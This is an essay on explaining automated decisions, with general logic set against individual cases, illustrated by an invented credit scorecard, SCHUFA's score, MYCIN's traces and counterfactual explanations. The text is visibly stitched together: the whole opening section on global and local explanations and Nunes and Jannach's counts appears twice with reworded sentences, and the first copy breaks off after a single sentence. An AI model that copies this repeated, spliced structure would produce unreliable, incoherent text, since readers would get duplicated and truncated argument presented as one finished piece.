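# Explaining a decision by the system's general logic instead of the reasoning in one case

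## What it means to explain a decision by its general logic

There are two ways to explain a decision that a computer system has made or recommended. A general explanation describes how the system decides across all cases, while a case explanation describes why it reached one particular decision. Machine learning researchers usually call these global and local explanations. The choice between them comes up wherever software makes decisions about people, from loans and welfare payments to the next film on a streaming service.

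Suppose a film service recommends a documentary to a viewer, and she asks, "Why am I seeing this?" The service could reply that similar users liked it. It could also list the steps behind this recommendation: it found the 40 viewers whose past ratings were closest to hers, 31 of them had rated the documentary, their average rating was 4.4 out of 5, and no film she hadn't seen scored higher. Both replies are true and seem to be about the documentary, but the service could give the first to every viewer about every film it recommends, while the second is true only of her and this film.

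*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021) defines a global explanation as an overview of what an algorithm does as a whole, and a local explanation as a more detailed description of how it came to a specific prediction. Its global explanations include summaries of how a model uses its inputs, facts about the training data, and even performance statistics. Including performance statistics stretches the term, because a lender can tell applicants that its scores are right nine times in ten, which is useful to know, without explaining how it decides.

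*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) makes the same distinction between how a trained model functions in general and how it behaved in a particular case. It adds that neither kind of explanation has to appeal to a scientific law. Each needs at most the relationships among the variables inside the model. So a general explanation of a credit score can correctly state that a higher income raises the score, whether or not people with higher incomes are more likely to repay.

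### Main logic and inference trace

In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support and Recommender Systems*, the computer scientists Nunes and Jannach (2017) counted how often designers had built each kind of explanation. They searched four databases in August 2016, found 1,209 papers and kept 217. Of those, 190 either proposed a technique for explaining a system's advice or described a tool that could explain itself. Nunes and Jannach labelled the content of each explanation with one or more of 17 codes.

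Two of the codes match the two replies about the documentary. An "inference trace" gives the reasoning steps that led to the suggestion, such as the chain of rules that the program triggered. "Inference and domain knowledge" covers information about the field of the decision or about the process, such as the main logic of the algorithm. Nunes and Jannach give the example of a recommendation "because similar users liked it". Traces appeared in 104 of the 190 studies, and inference and domain knowledge in 30. Other explanations of the single case gave the inputs that had determined the advice (29 studies) or the decisive features of the recommended option (25 studies).

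I would be wrong to read these figures as a measure of how designers explain systems today.

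## What it means to explain a decision by its general logic

There are two ways to explain a decision that a computer system has made or recommended. A general explanation describes how the system decides across all cases, while a case explanation gives the reasons for one particular decision. Machine learning researchers usually call these global and local explanations. The choice between them comes up wherever software decides something about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, grant a welfare payment or suggest a particular film.

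Suppose a film service recommends a documentary to a viewer and she asks why. The service could reply that similar users liked it. Or it could list the steps that led to this recommendation: it found the 40 viewers whose past ratings were closest to hers, 31 of them had rated the documentary, their average rating was 4.4 out of 5, and no other film she hadn't watched had a higher average. Both replies are true. The first seems to be about the documentary, but the service could give it to every viewer about every film it recommends. The list of steps is true only of this viewer and this film.

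Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, define a global explanation as an overview of what an algorithm does as a whole, and a local one as a more detailed description of how it came to a specific prediction. Their global category includes summaries of how a model uses its inputs, facts about the training data, and even performance statistics. Including performance statistics stretches the term, because a lender who reports that its scores are right nine times in ten gives applicants useful information without explaining how it decides.

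Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, also distinguish between how a trained model functions in general and how it behaved in a particular case. They add that neither kind of explanation has to appeal to a scientific law. At most, it has to describe the relationships among the variables inside the model. So a general explanation of a credit score can correctly state that a higher income raises the score, whether or not people with higher incomes are more likely to repay.

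### Main logic and inference trace

In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support and Recommender Systems*, the computer scientists Nunes and Jannach (2017) counted how often designers have built each kind of explanation. They searched four databases in August 2016, found 1,209 papers and kept 217. Of those, 190 either proposed a technique for explaining a system's advice or described a tool with an explanation facility. Nunes and Jannach labelled the content of each explanation with one or more of 17 codes.

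Two of the codes match the two replies about the documentary. An "inference trace" gives the reasoning steps that led to the suggestion, such as the chain of rules the program triggered. "Inference and domain knowledge" covers information about the field of the decision or about the process, such as the main logic of the algorithm. Nunes and Jannach give the example of a recommendation made "because similar users liked it". Traces appeared in 104 of the 190 studies, and the code that includes the main logic appeared in 30. Studies also explained the single case in other ways, with 29 pointing to the inputs that had determined the advice and 25 to the decisive features of the recommended option.

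The code behind the 30 also covers background knowledge about the field, so the number of studies that described the main logic is probably lower. On the other hand, Nunes and Jannach included only explanations that accompany a specific decision, which excludes help pages and manuals that describe a system in general terms. The figures also reflect the age of the systems. About two thirds worked from explicit knowledge, most often if-then rules written by specialists, and only about a quarter used machine learning. A rule-based program can produce a trace with little extra work by printing the rules it has just applied, but these traces were often hard for non-experts to follow, and in many cases they served only for debugging. The ratio of 104 to 30 is therefore good evidence about what designers of that period found easy to produce, but weak evidence about current practice.

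Nunes and Jannach's review ends with a taxonomy that divides information about a system's inference process into information about the method in general and information about the specific instance. A general explanation can give the idea behind the algorithm (it recommends what similar users like) or just the data it uses (it uses people's shopping history to find out what they like). An explanation of the instance can give a trace of the steps or information that describes no steps, such as how confident the system is in that decision.

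### Three meanings of "the logic"

An invented credit scorecard, Rule A, makes it easier to see what "the logic" of a decision might refer to. The lender computes:

score = 40
+ 25 if the applicant has never missed a payment
− 0.5 for each percentage point of the credit limit in use
+ 0.5 for each 1,000 euros of yearly income, counted up to 60,000 euros

The lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. Ana has missed a payment, uses 30% of her credit limit and earns 50,000 euros. Her score is 40 + 0 − 15 + 25 = 50, so the lender refuses her.

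Suppose the lender obtained the numbers in Rule A by fitting a statistical model to the repayment records of past borrowers. Someone who asks for the logic behind Ana's refusal could then mean any of three things. The first is the learning method, the procedure that turned old loans into a scorecard. If those borrowers had behaved differently, the same method would have produced different numbers. The second is the learned rule, the fixed mapping from inputs to outputs that the system applies after training. Here that is Rule A, which is the same for everyone. The third is the run on Ana's data, the sum that came to 50. An inference trace is a record of the run. European data protection law gives people a right to information about the "logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but that phrase alone does not specify which of the three is meant.

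The philosopher Kathleen Creel draws this kind of distinction most carefully, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. The paper is mainly about scientists who depend on software whose workings they cannot see, and it separates three forms of transparency.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, meaning the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Creel applies the term both to the algorithm that does the learning and to the one it produces, and in a footnote invites readers to split the category where that helps. The split is very helpful for explaining decisions, because people can understand the first algorithm without understanding the second. Creel gives two examples. In genetic programming, a computer recombines and mutates many candidate programs and keeps the ones that do best, so people can know what class of algorithm the winner belongs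 to without knowing the algorithm itself. With a deep neural network, engineers know how the learning works but may still be unable to tell how the trained network arrives at its classifications. Similarly, a bank that says it uses a neural network trained on past loans has explained almost nothing about the rule the network learned.

Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Creel cites cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey who implemented the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that their field had not known about. Likewise, a lender could publish Rule A in good faith while a typing mistake made its software compute something else.

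Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. For example, studying the algorithm won't reveal that cosmic rays corrupted the memory of a telescope hanging from a balloon. Similarly, if another customer's missed payment were recorded as Ana's, her score would be wrong even though Rule A and the code were correct.

Creel argues that a person can have any one of these forms without the others, whereas earlier philosophers expected that a step-by-step breakdown of a program would also explain its algorithm. Creel reasons that if one traceable path were enough, a model would count as transparent even when the only path anyone could follow was one that failed at once and printed an error message. Similarly, nobody could tell from Ana's sum, 40 + 0 − 15 + 25, that income stops counting at 60,000 euros.

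Functional transparency corresponds only roughly to general explanation, and run transparency only roughly to case explanation. LIME, a widely used tool, explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the system's behaviour around that case. For a patient whom a diagnostic system has classified as having flu, it might return "sneeze, headache, no fatigue". This is clearly a case explanation, yet Creel counts it as a partial gain in functional transparency, because it describes the part of the algorithm that bears on the decision, and denies that it improves run transparency. Creel sorts knowledge by the layer of the system it concerns, while general and case explanations differ in how many decisions they cover.

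The vocabulary also varies between papers. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026), which models what information people in different roles can obtain from a system, restates Creel's three forms but uses "structural" in a sense often closer to Creel's "functional". Readers therefore have to check what these words mean in each new paper.

### General answers to particular questions

People who ask for an explanation mostly ask about their own case, but the answer may describe the system's general logic instead. In the documentary example, the question was about one film, but the reply, "similar users liked it," was general.

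Microsoft's *Pattern 11B*, one of its design patterns for teams that build AI products, explicitly recommends offering an explanation of how the system decides in general. It lists several situations that call for one, including when a user wants to see the system's reasoning "about a specific action". Microsoft's *G11-A*, the companion pattern for case explanations, lists the same situation in the same words. The designer therefore has to judge whether the user needs to understand the system or the particular decision. Under *Pattern 11B*, designers should avoid a general explanation so vague that it fails to explain this specific system. Under *G11-A*, they should avoid any hint that a case explanation might hold for other decisions.

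A general explanation can sound like the reason for a particular decision. Ben David and colleagues had people play a game in which they ran a lemonade stand and received daily advice on how many cups to make. For one group, each piece of advice opened with "Based on data from lemonade stands over several years" and went on to recommend, say, six cups. This reads like a reason for making six, but the same opening came before every recommendation, whatever the number. Another group's version added "your previous sales, and market demand" to the list of data. That sounds more personal, but it also stayed the same each day and gave no figures for sales or demand. A practical way to tell that an explanation is general is to check whether the same words would still be true of a different person or decision.

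Recent complaints about credit scoring in Germany show that people who ask about their own case may receive a general explanation instead. SCHUFA, a credit bureau that holds data on about 68 million people, introduced a new score in 2026. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, examines cases that people brought to advice centres between March and May of that year. One person had asked how SCHUFA arrived at the score and reported receiving only "a general explanation", with no reply to the specific questions. Others also described receiving general remarks about the procedure. The federation used especially striking cases and states that they do not show how common the problem is. They do show that some people notice and mind the difference between the two kinds of explanation, even without technical terms for it.

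### Four levels of disclosure

General explanations also differ greatly in their level of disclosure, meaning how much of the general logic the lender reveals. "We use a scorecard" and the complete text of Rule A both describe how the lender decides across all cases, but the second reveals far more. Four levels are enough for most purposes: the name of the method, the inputs, the direction and ranking of the inputs, and the full rule. Here is what Ana would hear at each level, with a case explanation for contrast.

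| What the lender discloses | What it tells Ana |
|---|---|
| Name of the method | "We assess applications with a statistical scorecard, which we fitted to the repayment records of past borrowers." |
| Inputs | "The scorecard uses your payment history, the share of your credit limit in use, and your income." |
| Direction and ranking | "The share of your credit limit in use matters most, and a higher share lowers your score. Income comes second, and a higher income raises it. Payment history comes third, and a missed payment lowers it." |
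| Full rule | "Everyone starts with 40 points. We add 25 if you have never missed a payment. We subtract half a point for each percentage point of your credit limit in use. We add half a point for each 1,000 euros of yearly income, up to 60,000 euros. We approve at 60 points." |
| Case explanation | "You scored 50 and needed 60. If you had never missed a payment, you would have scored 75 and we would have approved you." |

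The method's name mostly describes how the rule was learned. From the inputs onwards, the lender discloses more and more of the learned rule itself, so a later level doesn't necessarily include everything in the earlier ones. For example, a lender could publish Rule A in full without mentioning that its numbers came from past borrowers.

Designers have the most choice at the middle levels. Microsoft's *G11-D* describes explanations that list the attributes a system uses, perhaps with the importance of each, and notes that such a list can cover either one decision or the system's general behaviour. A general list needs a definition of "importance". The table ranks inputs by the largest number of points each can move the score: 50 for credit use, 30 for income and 25 for payment history. A lender could just as well rank them by how much they separate its actual applicants. If nearly all of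 those applicants used between 20% and 40% of their limit, credit use would shift their scores by at most 10 points, and payment history could easily come first. Both rankings would describe Rule A accurately, but neither has to match the case of Ana, who lost more points for the missed payment than for her credit use.

Only the full rule is detailed enough for Ana to calculate her own score of 50, provided she knows the figures the lender holds on her. It has to include the threshold, or she would learn her score but not why it was too low.

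SCHUFA's new score comes close to this level. It runs from 100 to 999 points and has twelve criteria. Biallo (2026), a German consumer finance publication, explains that each criterion carries points and that a high total indicates good creditworthiness. For example, SCHUFA publishes that a person gets 0 points if their identity is unchecked and 38 if it has been verified, much like the line for missed payments in Rule A. SCHUFA calls the result the world's first "completely transparent" score for credit checks. Yet the complaints that vzbv collected concern this score, and some came from people who knew the criteria well enough to object to one by name. Part of the trouble may be that the published point scale covers the score but not the decisions based on it. Banks and shops use the score to decide on contracts and terms, and SCHUFA's list of criteria has no equivalent of "we approve at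 60 points".

Rule A has three inputs, and its full text fits into a few sentences. Many learned rules can't be stated so briefly. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe machine learning systems whose internal state consists of millions of interdependent values, and which may be too complex for anyone to comprehend. A company could reach the highest level of disclosure by publishing every one of those values, yet most readers would learn less from them than from a short ranking of inputs. The levels measure how much of the rule a person has received, not how much the person has understood.

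The case explanation in the table is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the decision to change. The lender could instead have given Ana the trace, 40 + 0 − 15 + 25 = 50. It could also have told her that if she had been using 10% of her credit limit instead of 30%, she would have scored exactly 60 and got the loan, even with the missed payment.

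## The case for explaining only the general logic

The lender could give Ana any of the general explanations in the table before she applies, but it can't write her case explanation until it has decided. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) built an argument on this difference in timing in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, which examines what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, requires of organisations that automate decisions.

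Wachter and colleagues divide explanations by subject and by timing. An explanation can cover "system functionality" or a specific decision, which is roughly the split between general and case explanations, except that functionality also includes the system's significance and the consequences its operator expects. Either kind might come before the decision (ex ante) or after it (ex post), but they argue that only three of these four combinations are possible. After scoring a customer, a credit bureau can explain both how its scoring works and why this customer got this score. Before scoring, it can explain only how the scoring works, because the rationale of a specific decision "cannot be known before the decision is made". A law that requires an explanation in advance can therefore require only a general one.

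Wachter and colleagues allow an exception for simple models that a company discloses in full. Rule A is one of these, because Ana could have used its full text to work out her score before she applied. The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles based much of their reply on a similar point. The division by subject is also somewhat blurred. Wachter and colleagues list the weighting of features among the things that explain a specific decision, yet the weights in Rule A are the same for everyone. Their category of "functionality" often covers little more than the inputs and the type of method.

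The timing argument shows that only a general explanation can be given before a decision, but it doesn't rule out explaining the case afterward. Wachter and colleagues call the lack of a right to case explanations "a critical gap in transparency and accountability" and recommend adding that right to the law. The terms used to argue that general explanations are enough come from their paper, but the best reasons for that view come from the philosophers Kate Vredenburgh and Seth Lazar, who hold it only with qualifications.

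### Rules that people can plan around

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) starts from Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the police arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge or the rules of the court. He can't appeal effectively, and he never had the chance to avoid punishment by obeying the rules. An explanation after the verdict might help him appeal, but only rules announced beforehand could have given him the chance to obey them.

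Josef K. lacks what Vredenburgh calls "informed self-advocacy", which consists of having a say in the rules, following them to reach one's goals, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. People have a strong claim to it in institutions they can't avoid, such as courts and welfare offices. Planning matters because qualifying for a job or a loan can take a series of steps over a long time. If Ana doesn't learn that credit use counts against her until the lender refuses her, the information may help with her next application but comes too late for this one.

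Vredenburgh concludes that decision-makers owe people "high-level descriptions of the relevant rules", which correspond to Creel's functional transparency. They also owe the reasons for those rules, or information about what people generally must do to get the result they want. Tailoring every explanation to its recipient would be too burdensome, because organisations would have to collect extensive data about individuals and document each decision in minute detail.

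General reasons can also matter after a decision. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most people in Behm's position would not have filed one, because a result alone doesn't show why an employer considers the test relevant or whether it should. The employer's reasons for using the test are the same for every applicant. But Behm also needed to know his own result, because without it he would not have known that the test was worth challenging.

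Vredenburgh accepts that some decisions require "more personalized explanations". When people on low incomes depend on credit to get an education, for example, correcting mistakes in their loan applications matters more. Vredenburgh also says institutions should provide free experts to help people use the general rules. But a caseworker who tells a welfare applicant which signature is missing is giving a case explanation, so the proposal relies on case explanations more than its emphasis on rules suggests.

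According to a summary in MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that a right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Their objection applies to general explanations as well as explanations of individual cases.

### An account for the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, begins with the public instead of the person the decision affects. Governments and large platforms use computer systems to make and enforce rules, which gives them power over everyone subject to those rules. In a democracy they need the public's authorisation for that power, and people can't meaningfully authorise what they can't check. Lazar imagines a town that secretly deputises 100 people at random as litter constables and keeps no record. When a constable orders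 a passer-by to pick up some litter, neither can establish that the constable has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to confer it.

If the duty to explain is owed mainly to the political community, the decision system is the natural thing to explain. The powerful don't have to explain every decision, but they must preserve "the possibility of providing such explanations if called on to do so". A reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out which rules the system applies, what data its developers trained it on, whether small changes in the input would flip its results, and who authorised its use. Citizens don't need a detailed technical account of the model. This approach works best where each decision is minor but the total effect is large, as when a platform decides which posts to promote.

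Lazar still sees some value in explaining individual cases. In Lazar's view, the people a decision affects are also owed an explanation, and an institution might satisfy the public by showing that its individual decisions are legitimate. Lazar also recommends testing individual cases by comparing two people who differ only in something that should be irrelevant, such as race.

A public account has a practical advantage when the rule itself is wrong. Both philosophers discuss Robodebt, an Australian government system that sent people notices of alleged welfare overpayments. The system assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned 26,000 dollars in half the year and claimed benefits in the other half, when she earned nothing. Averaging would assign her 1,000 dollars in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 when she had no income,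 creating a debt she didn't owe.

Vredenburgh reports that public awareness campaigns released the general method, which allowed people to correct mistakes without detailed information about their own notices. A trace of one notice would in principle have shown the same averaging of earnings, but only to its recipient. The public description reached everyone with uneven earnings and let people who had received no notice judge the rule too, though it would not have helped someone whose income a clerk had mistyped.

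### What MYCIN's traces left out

Early medical software provides practical evidence for general explanations. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections by applying several hundred if-then rules. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that MYCIN's developer, Edward Shortliffe, added a command that displayed the rule the program was using, and that the team later translated the rules into English so that doctors could read them.

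*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) shows how this worked. MYCIN prompts a doctor to enter whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY, and the program explains that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. A second WHY leads to the question of whether the patient has received steroids. A third leads to a rule that counts *E. coli* and two other kinds of bacteria as possible causes of bacterial meningitis in a patient on steroids. This is an accurate inference trace, with each step linked to the next.

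Clancey found the traces inadequate while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules. Among other things, the traces lacked the reasons for the rules. The steroid rule didn't mention that steroids weaken the immune response, which allows bacteria that normally live in the body to cause an infection. Another rule was against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but it didn't mention that the drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken teeth.

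The traces also omitted the strategy. The steroid rule checked for meningitis before checking whether it was bacterial because the rule's author was working from the general to the specific, but only the order of the conditions reflected that plan. Sometimes the order reflected no plan, because MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order and might ask a question first only because someone had entered that rule first.

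NEOMYCIN, MYCIN's successor, stored its diagnostic strategy in separate, abstract rules that it could state to users. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, compare two reasons the program could give for asking whether a patient takes any medication. The first is to find out whether she takes penicillin. The second adds, "I ask a general question before a specific one when possible." They wanted NEOMYCIN to give the second because a student could use the principle with the next patient. They also describe William Swartout's program XPLAIN, which referred to general principles of its field in its explanations. XPLAIN drew on a record of the reasoning behind the consultation program's construction, the kind of background that MYCIN's rule authors had not written down.

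This history is good evidence that a complete trace can still leave people without the understanding they need. It is weaker evidence that a general explanation can replace the trace, because the reply that Hasling and colleagues preferred kept the step from the case and added the principle. The intended users also included students who wanted to learn a method, while Ana wants a loan.

A specialist wrote the tetracycline rule for a reason that Clancey could recover, but a rule in a modern system may have no such reason behind it. The 25 points for payment history in Rule A came from fitting a model to old loans, so the lender can cite the repayment records but perhaps nothing more. Clancey later became more cautious even about rules that people had written. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he called their justifications "post-hoc design rationales", which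 help people interpret and improve a rule but don't prove it correct.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

General explanations are usually cheaper because, as Ben David and colleagues point out, a company has to compute a separate explanation for each case, while one general explanation can serve the entire system. A general explanation can also help win people's trust before they have used the system.

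How much explaining only the general logic saves depends on the system. Printing Ana's sum would cost the lender almost nothing. Vredenburgh objects to the cost of personalised explanations, but notes that computer scientists already have cheap tools for identifying the criteria that determined a particular decision and their weights. Paying staff to answer questions and check whether the data were right would probably cost more.

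General explanations can also reveal less about people. Rule A contains no facts about any individual, but the explanation of Ana's case reveals her missed payment to anyone who opens her post. Ana presumably knows about the payment, so the stronger concern is other people's data. The trace for the documentary in the earlier example relied on the ratings of 40 other viewers, and a service that showed those ratings in detail might reveal a viewer's tastes to someone who could recognise that viewer.

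Trade secrets have had more influence on the law. Wachter and colleagues reviewed how European countries applied the data protection directive that preceded the GDPR. In France and the United Kingdom, people could learn which factors a system considered but not the exact weight of each. In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that SCHUFA could withhold its scoring formula, weights and comparison groups. The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled that authorities or courts must weigh such secrecy claims case by case.

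SCHUFA now publishes the criteria and points for its new score, which suggests that a credit bureau can operate without keeping all of this secret. More importantly, secrecy is a reason to prefer general explanations only when they are vague. Publishing Rule A in full would reveal far more than telling Ana that her missed payment counted against her. The planning argument favors detail, since Ana can plan much better if she knows the points and the threshold. A lender that wants to protect its formula and still help applicants plan might disclose only whether each input raises or lowers the score and how the inputs rank. Ana would then know to reduce her credit use, but not by how much.

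### Gaming the rule

Companies also worry that people will exploit a rule once they know it. Suppose Ana owes 3,000 euros on a credit limit of 10,000, which is the 30% credit use in her application. If she repays 2,000 euros, her credit use falls to 10% and her score under Rule A rises to 60, enough for approval. She would get the same score if she instead persuaded her bank to raise her limit to 30,000 euros, even though she would still owe 3,000. Wachter and colleagues report that German legal commentators accepted the risk of manipulation as a ground for withholding the weights.

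Vredenburgh's response is to tell people what causes the outcome the rule is supposed to measure. A university ranking might use access to recreational facilities as a sign of student welfare, and universities that knew this could build gyms without making students better off. Explaining what improves welfare would encourage more useful changes. This may reduce gaming, but it can't remove the incentive while the ranking still rewards gyms.

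Lazar would instead explain the system to the public's representatives, in confidence where necessary, much as the armed forces can brief elected representatives without informing the enemy. That preserves public oversight, but Ana can't plan around a rule that only a parliamentary committee has seen, and the ability to plan is the benefit Vredenburgh cares about most.

Case explanations don't solve the problem either, because people can pool them. Suppose the lender keeps Rule A secret but tells all applicants their score and the 60 points they needed. Five of them compare letters:

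| Applicant | Missed a payment | Credit use | Yearly income (euros) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 30% | 50,000 | 50 |
| Ben | No | 30% | 50,000 | 75 |
| Carla | Yes | 10% | 50,000 | 60 |
| David | Yes | 30% | 40,000 | 45 |
| Eva | Yes | 30% | 80,000 | 55 |

Ben differs from Ana only in never having missed a payment, so that must be worth 25 points. Carla's credit use is 20 percentage points lower than Ana's and her score is 10 points higher, so each percentage point of credit use lowers the score by half a point. David earns 10,000 euros less than Ana and scores 5 points less, so each 1,000 euros of income adds half a point. Subtracting these effects from Ana's score leaves a starting value of 40. Eva earns 30,000 euros more than Ana but scores only 5 points more, instead of 15, so income apparently stops counting at 60,000 euros, which completes the group's reconstruction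 of Rule A.

These applicants are conveniently similar, and they still have to guess that the score is a sum with a cap on income. A complex model would require many more cases and would probably yield only an approximation. But a loan broker with thousands of clients could collect that many cases, and more detailed case explanations would speed up the work. The two counterfactual explanations that the lender could give Ana, about her missed payment and her credit use, would reveal two of the weights without anyone else's letter. A lender that fears gaming therefore has a reason to leave numbers out of both kinds of explanation, but little reason to prefer one kind over the other.

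## The case for explaining the individual decision

Publishing Rule A helps people who are still deciding whether to apply. The lender has already turned Ana down, so she needs to know what counted in her own case. Mittelstadt and colleagues contrast developers' questions, such as whether a system works as intended, with those of the people affected by its decisions, who are more likely to wonder whether it treated them fairly or what they could do differently next time. They also draw on research in philosophy and psychology about "why" questions. Good answers tend to be contrastive, explaining why one thing happened instead of another, and selective, picking a few causes out of many. A description of the scorecard doesn't explain why the lender refused Ana instead of approving her, or pick out the main causes of the refusal.

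Ana could use an explanation of her case to correct an error, contest the result, or improve her chances next time. These uses require different information.

### What each use requires

To correct an error, Ana needs to see the data the lender used and know which items mattered. European law lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected. But as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell point out in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), organisations don't have to tell people which records most influenced a decision, and someone with a large file might have to check tens of thousands of items. A person who learns that low income led to the refusal can check the income figure first.

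A single reason can also lead people to fix the wrong problem. Suppose the missed payment in Ana's file belongs to another customer, and the lender tells her only that she would have got the loan with lower credit use. This is true, but she could pay down her debt without ever finding the mistake. A trace that lists the recorded values and their points is more useful than advice for finding such mistakes.

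A person can also contest a result by accepting the data but objecting to what the lender did with it. To do that, she needs to know which factors weighed most heavily against her, including any she can't change. Those reasons may expose a wrong figure or a doubtful inference if the system's assessment still plays a part in the review, but they will have little effect on the new decision if a member of staff ignores the system's output and decides the case afresh.

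Knowing that a factor counted in a decision doesn't settle whether it should have. Selbst and Barocas, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that people usually judge this by intuition. But people often value machine learning because it finds statistical relationships that defy intuition, so Selbst and Barocas recommend explaining how the developers arrived at the model, which is general information. Someone who contests a refusal may therefore need a case explanation to find out what to object to, and a general one to argue that the factor shouldn't have counted.

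Applicants who want to improve their prospects need the most information: what change would be enough, what has to stay the same in the meantime, and whether the lender will still be using the same rule. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) discusses a lender that considers income and length of employment. Suppose the lender tells an applicant only that a higher income would have been enough. He takes a better-paid job, which resets his length of employment to zero, and the lender refuses him again. If he had waited for a raise in his old job, a smaller increase might have been enough, because his length of employment would have grown too.

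### The nearest change that alters the output

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations to help people understand, contest and alter decisions. In their example, an applicant earning £30,000 learns that the lender would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000.

Wachter and colleagues take the idea of a counterfactual explanation from the philosophy of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she wouldn't believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition to say that a fact explains someone's belief if she wouldn't hold the belief if the fact were different. If someone trusts her neighbour only because he is a Capricorn, his star sign explains her trust, whether or not Capricorns are trustworthy. So a counterfactual, like a general explanation, only has to be true of the model.

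To find one, the method starts from a trained model f, a person's data x and a desired output y′. It searches for altered data x′ by solving:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the model's output for the altered data is from the desired output, y′, and the second measures how much the data have changed. λ sets how much the first term counts, and the search raises it step by step until the output is close enough to y′. The search works much like training a model, except that it changes the data and keeps the model's weights fixed.

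Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance as a starting point:

d(x, x′) = the sum, over all inputs k, of |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. For income, it is the median distance between each person's income and the median income. Dividing by it lets an input that varies widely between people change more for the same penalty. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones favours solutions that change only one or two inputs, which are easier to put in a letter.

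They tested several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade average and entrance exam score (the LSAT). For five students, they asked what would have to differ for the network to predict an average result. With plain squared distances, the search produced fractional and negative values for race, which the data recorded as 0 for white and 1 for black. When they allowed only 0 or 1, the search gave one student a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. With the distance above, and race still restricted to 0 or 1, the search left the grade averages unchanged and gave readable answers. That student, who had scored 18.3 on the LSAT, would have needed 34.9. The answers for both black students included changing their race to white.

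A counterfactual can therefore show that a decision depended on race, but it can't show that it didn't. The search never changed the race of the white students, although the same network was used for them.

### Leaving the logic out

Wachter and colleagues offer counterfactuals as a way to avoid describing the system's logic. Even their small network has 941 weights, while people can hold only about seven items in working memory. They warn that a law requiring the logic to be explained in terms a layperson can understand might rule out many standard methods. A counterfactual mentions only facts outside the system, such as income, so its reader needn't know how the system turns input into output. It also reveals little of the formula and nobody else's data, which makes it easier for companies to accept.

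But a counterfactual describes the model at only two points, the real case and the altered one. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people who have been in their job for two to four years and marks down those who have stayed for five or more. Someone who knew only that another year in the job would have helped could easily wait too long and be marked down. Despite their paper's title, Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals may not be enough where people need to understand how the system functions, and they want work on more general explanations to continue.

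### Which counterfactual?

One refusal usually has many counterfactuals. Ana's has at least two, one about her missed payment and one about her credit use. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary reasons from sufficient ones. Roughly, a necessary reason is something that had to differ for the decision to change, while a sufficient reason is a change that would have been enough. Necessary reasons are concise but don't always exist. For example, either of Ana's changes would have been enough, so neither was necessary. Sufficient reasons always exist, but there can be very many.

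Both kinds are also generally intractable to compute, which seems at odds with Wachter and colleagues' claim that counterfactuals are simple to compute. But their search keeps the best counterfactual it finds from several random starting points, without proving that no nearer one exists.

Barocas and colleagues object that having to choose among counterfactuals gives the decision-maker a new kind of power. Part of the choice is hidden in the distance measure. Suppose an applicant would qualify with either 4,000 dollars more income or six more months in his job. If one lender's data makes 5,000 dollars equivalent to a year of employment, the extra income counts as 0.8 years, so the lender tells him to wait six months. If a competitor's data makes 10,000 dollars equivalent to a year, the same income counts as only 0.4 years, and the competitor tells him to earn more. Neither scale reflects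 how hard each change would be for him. A lender could also steer people deliberately, for instance by telling them how to qualify for a high-interest loan but not for a cheaper one.

Wachter and colleagues would give people several varied counterfactuals so they can pick the one that suits them. Barocas and colleagues find this promising, but warn that enough counterfactuals could reveal the model, much as the five applicants' letters revealed Rule A, and that companies will resist the proposal for this reason. At a minimum, they want decision-makers to disclose how they generate explanations, which would itself be a kind of general explanation.

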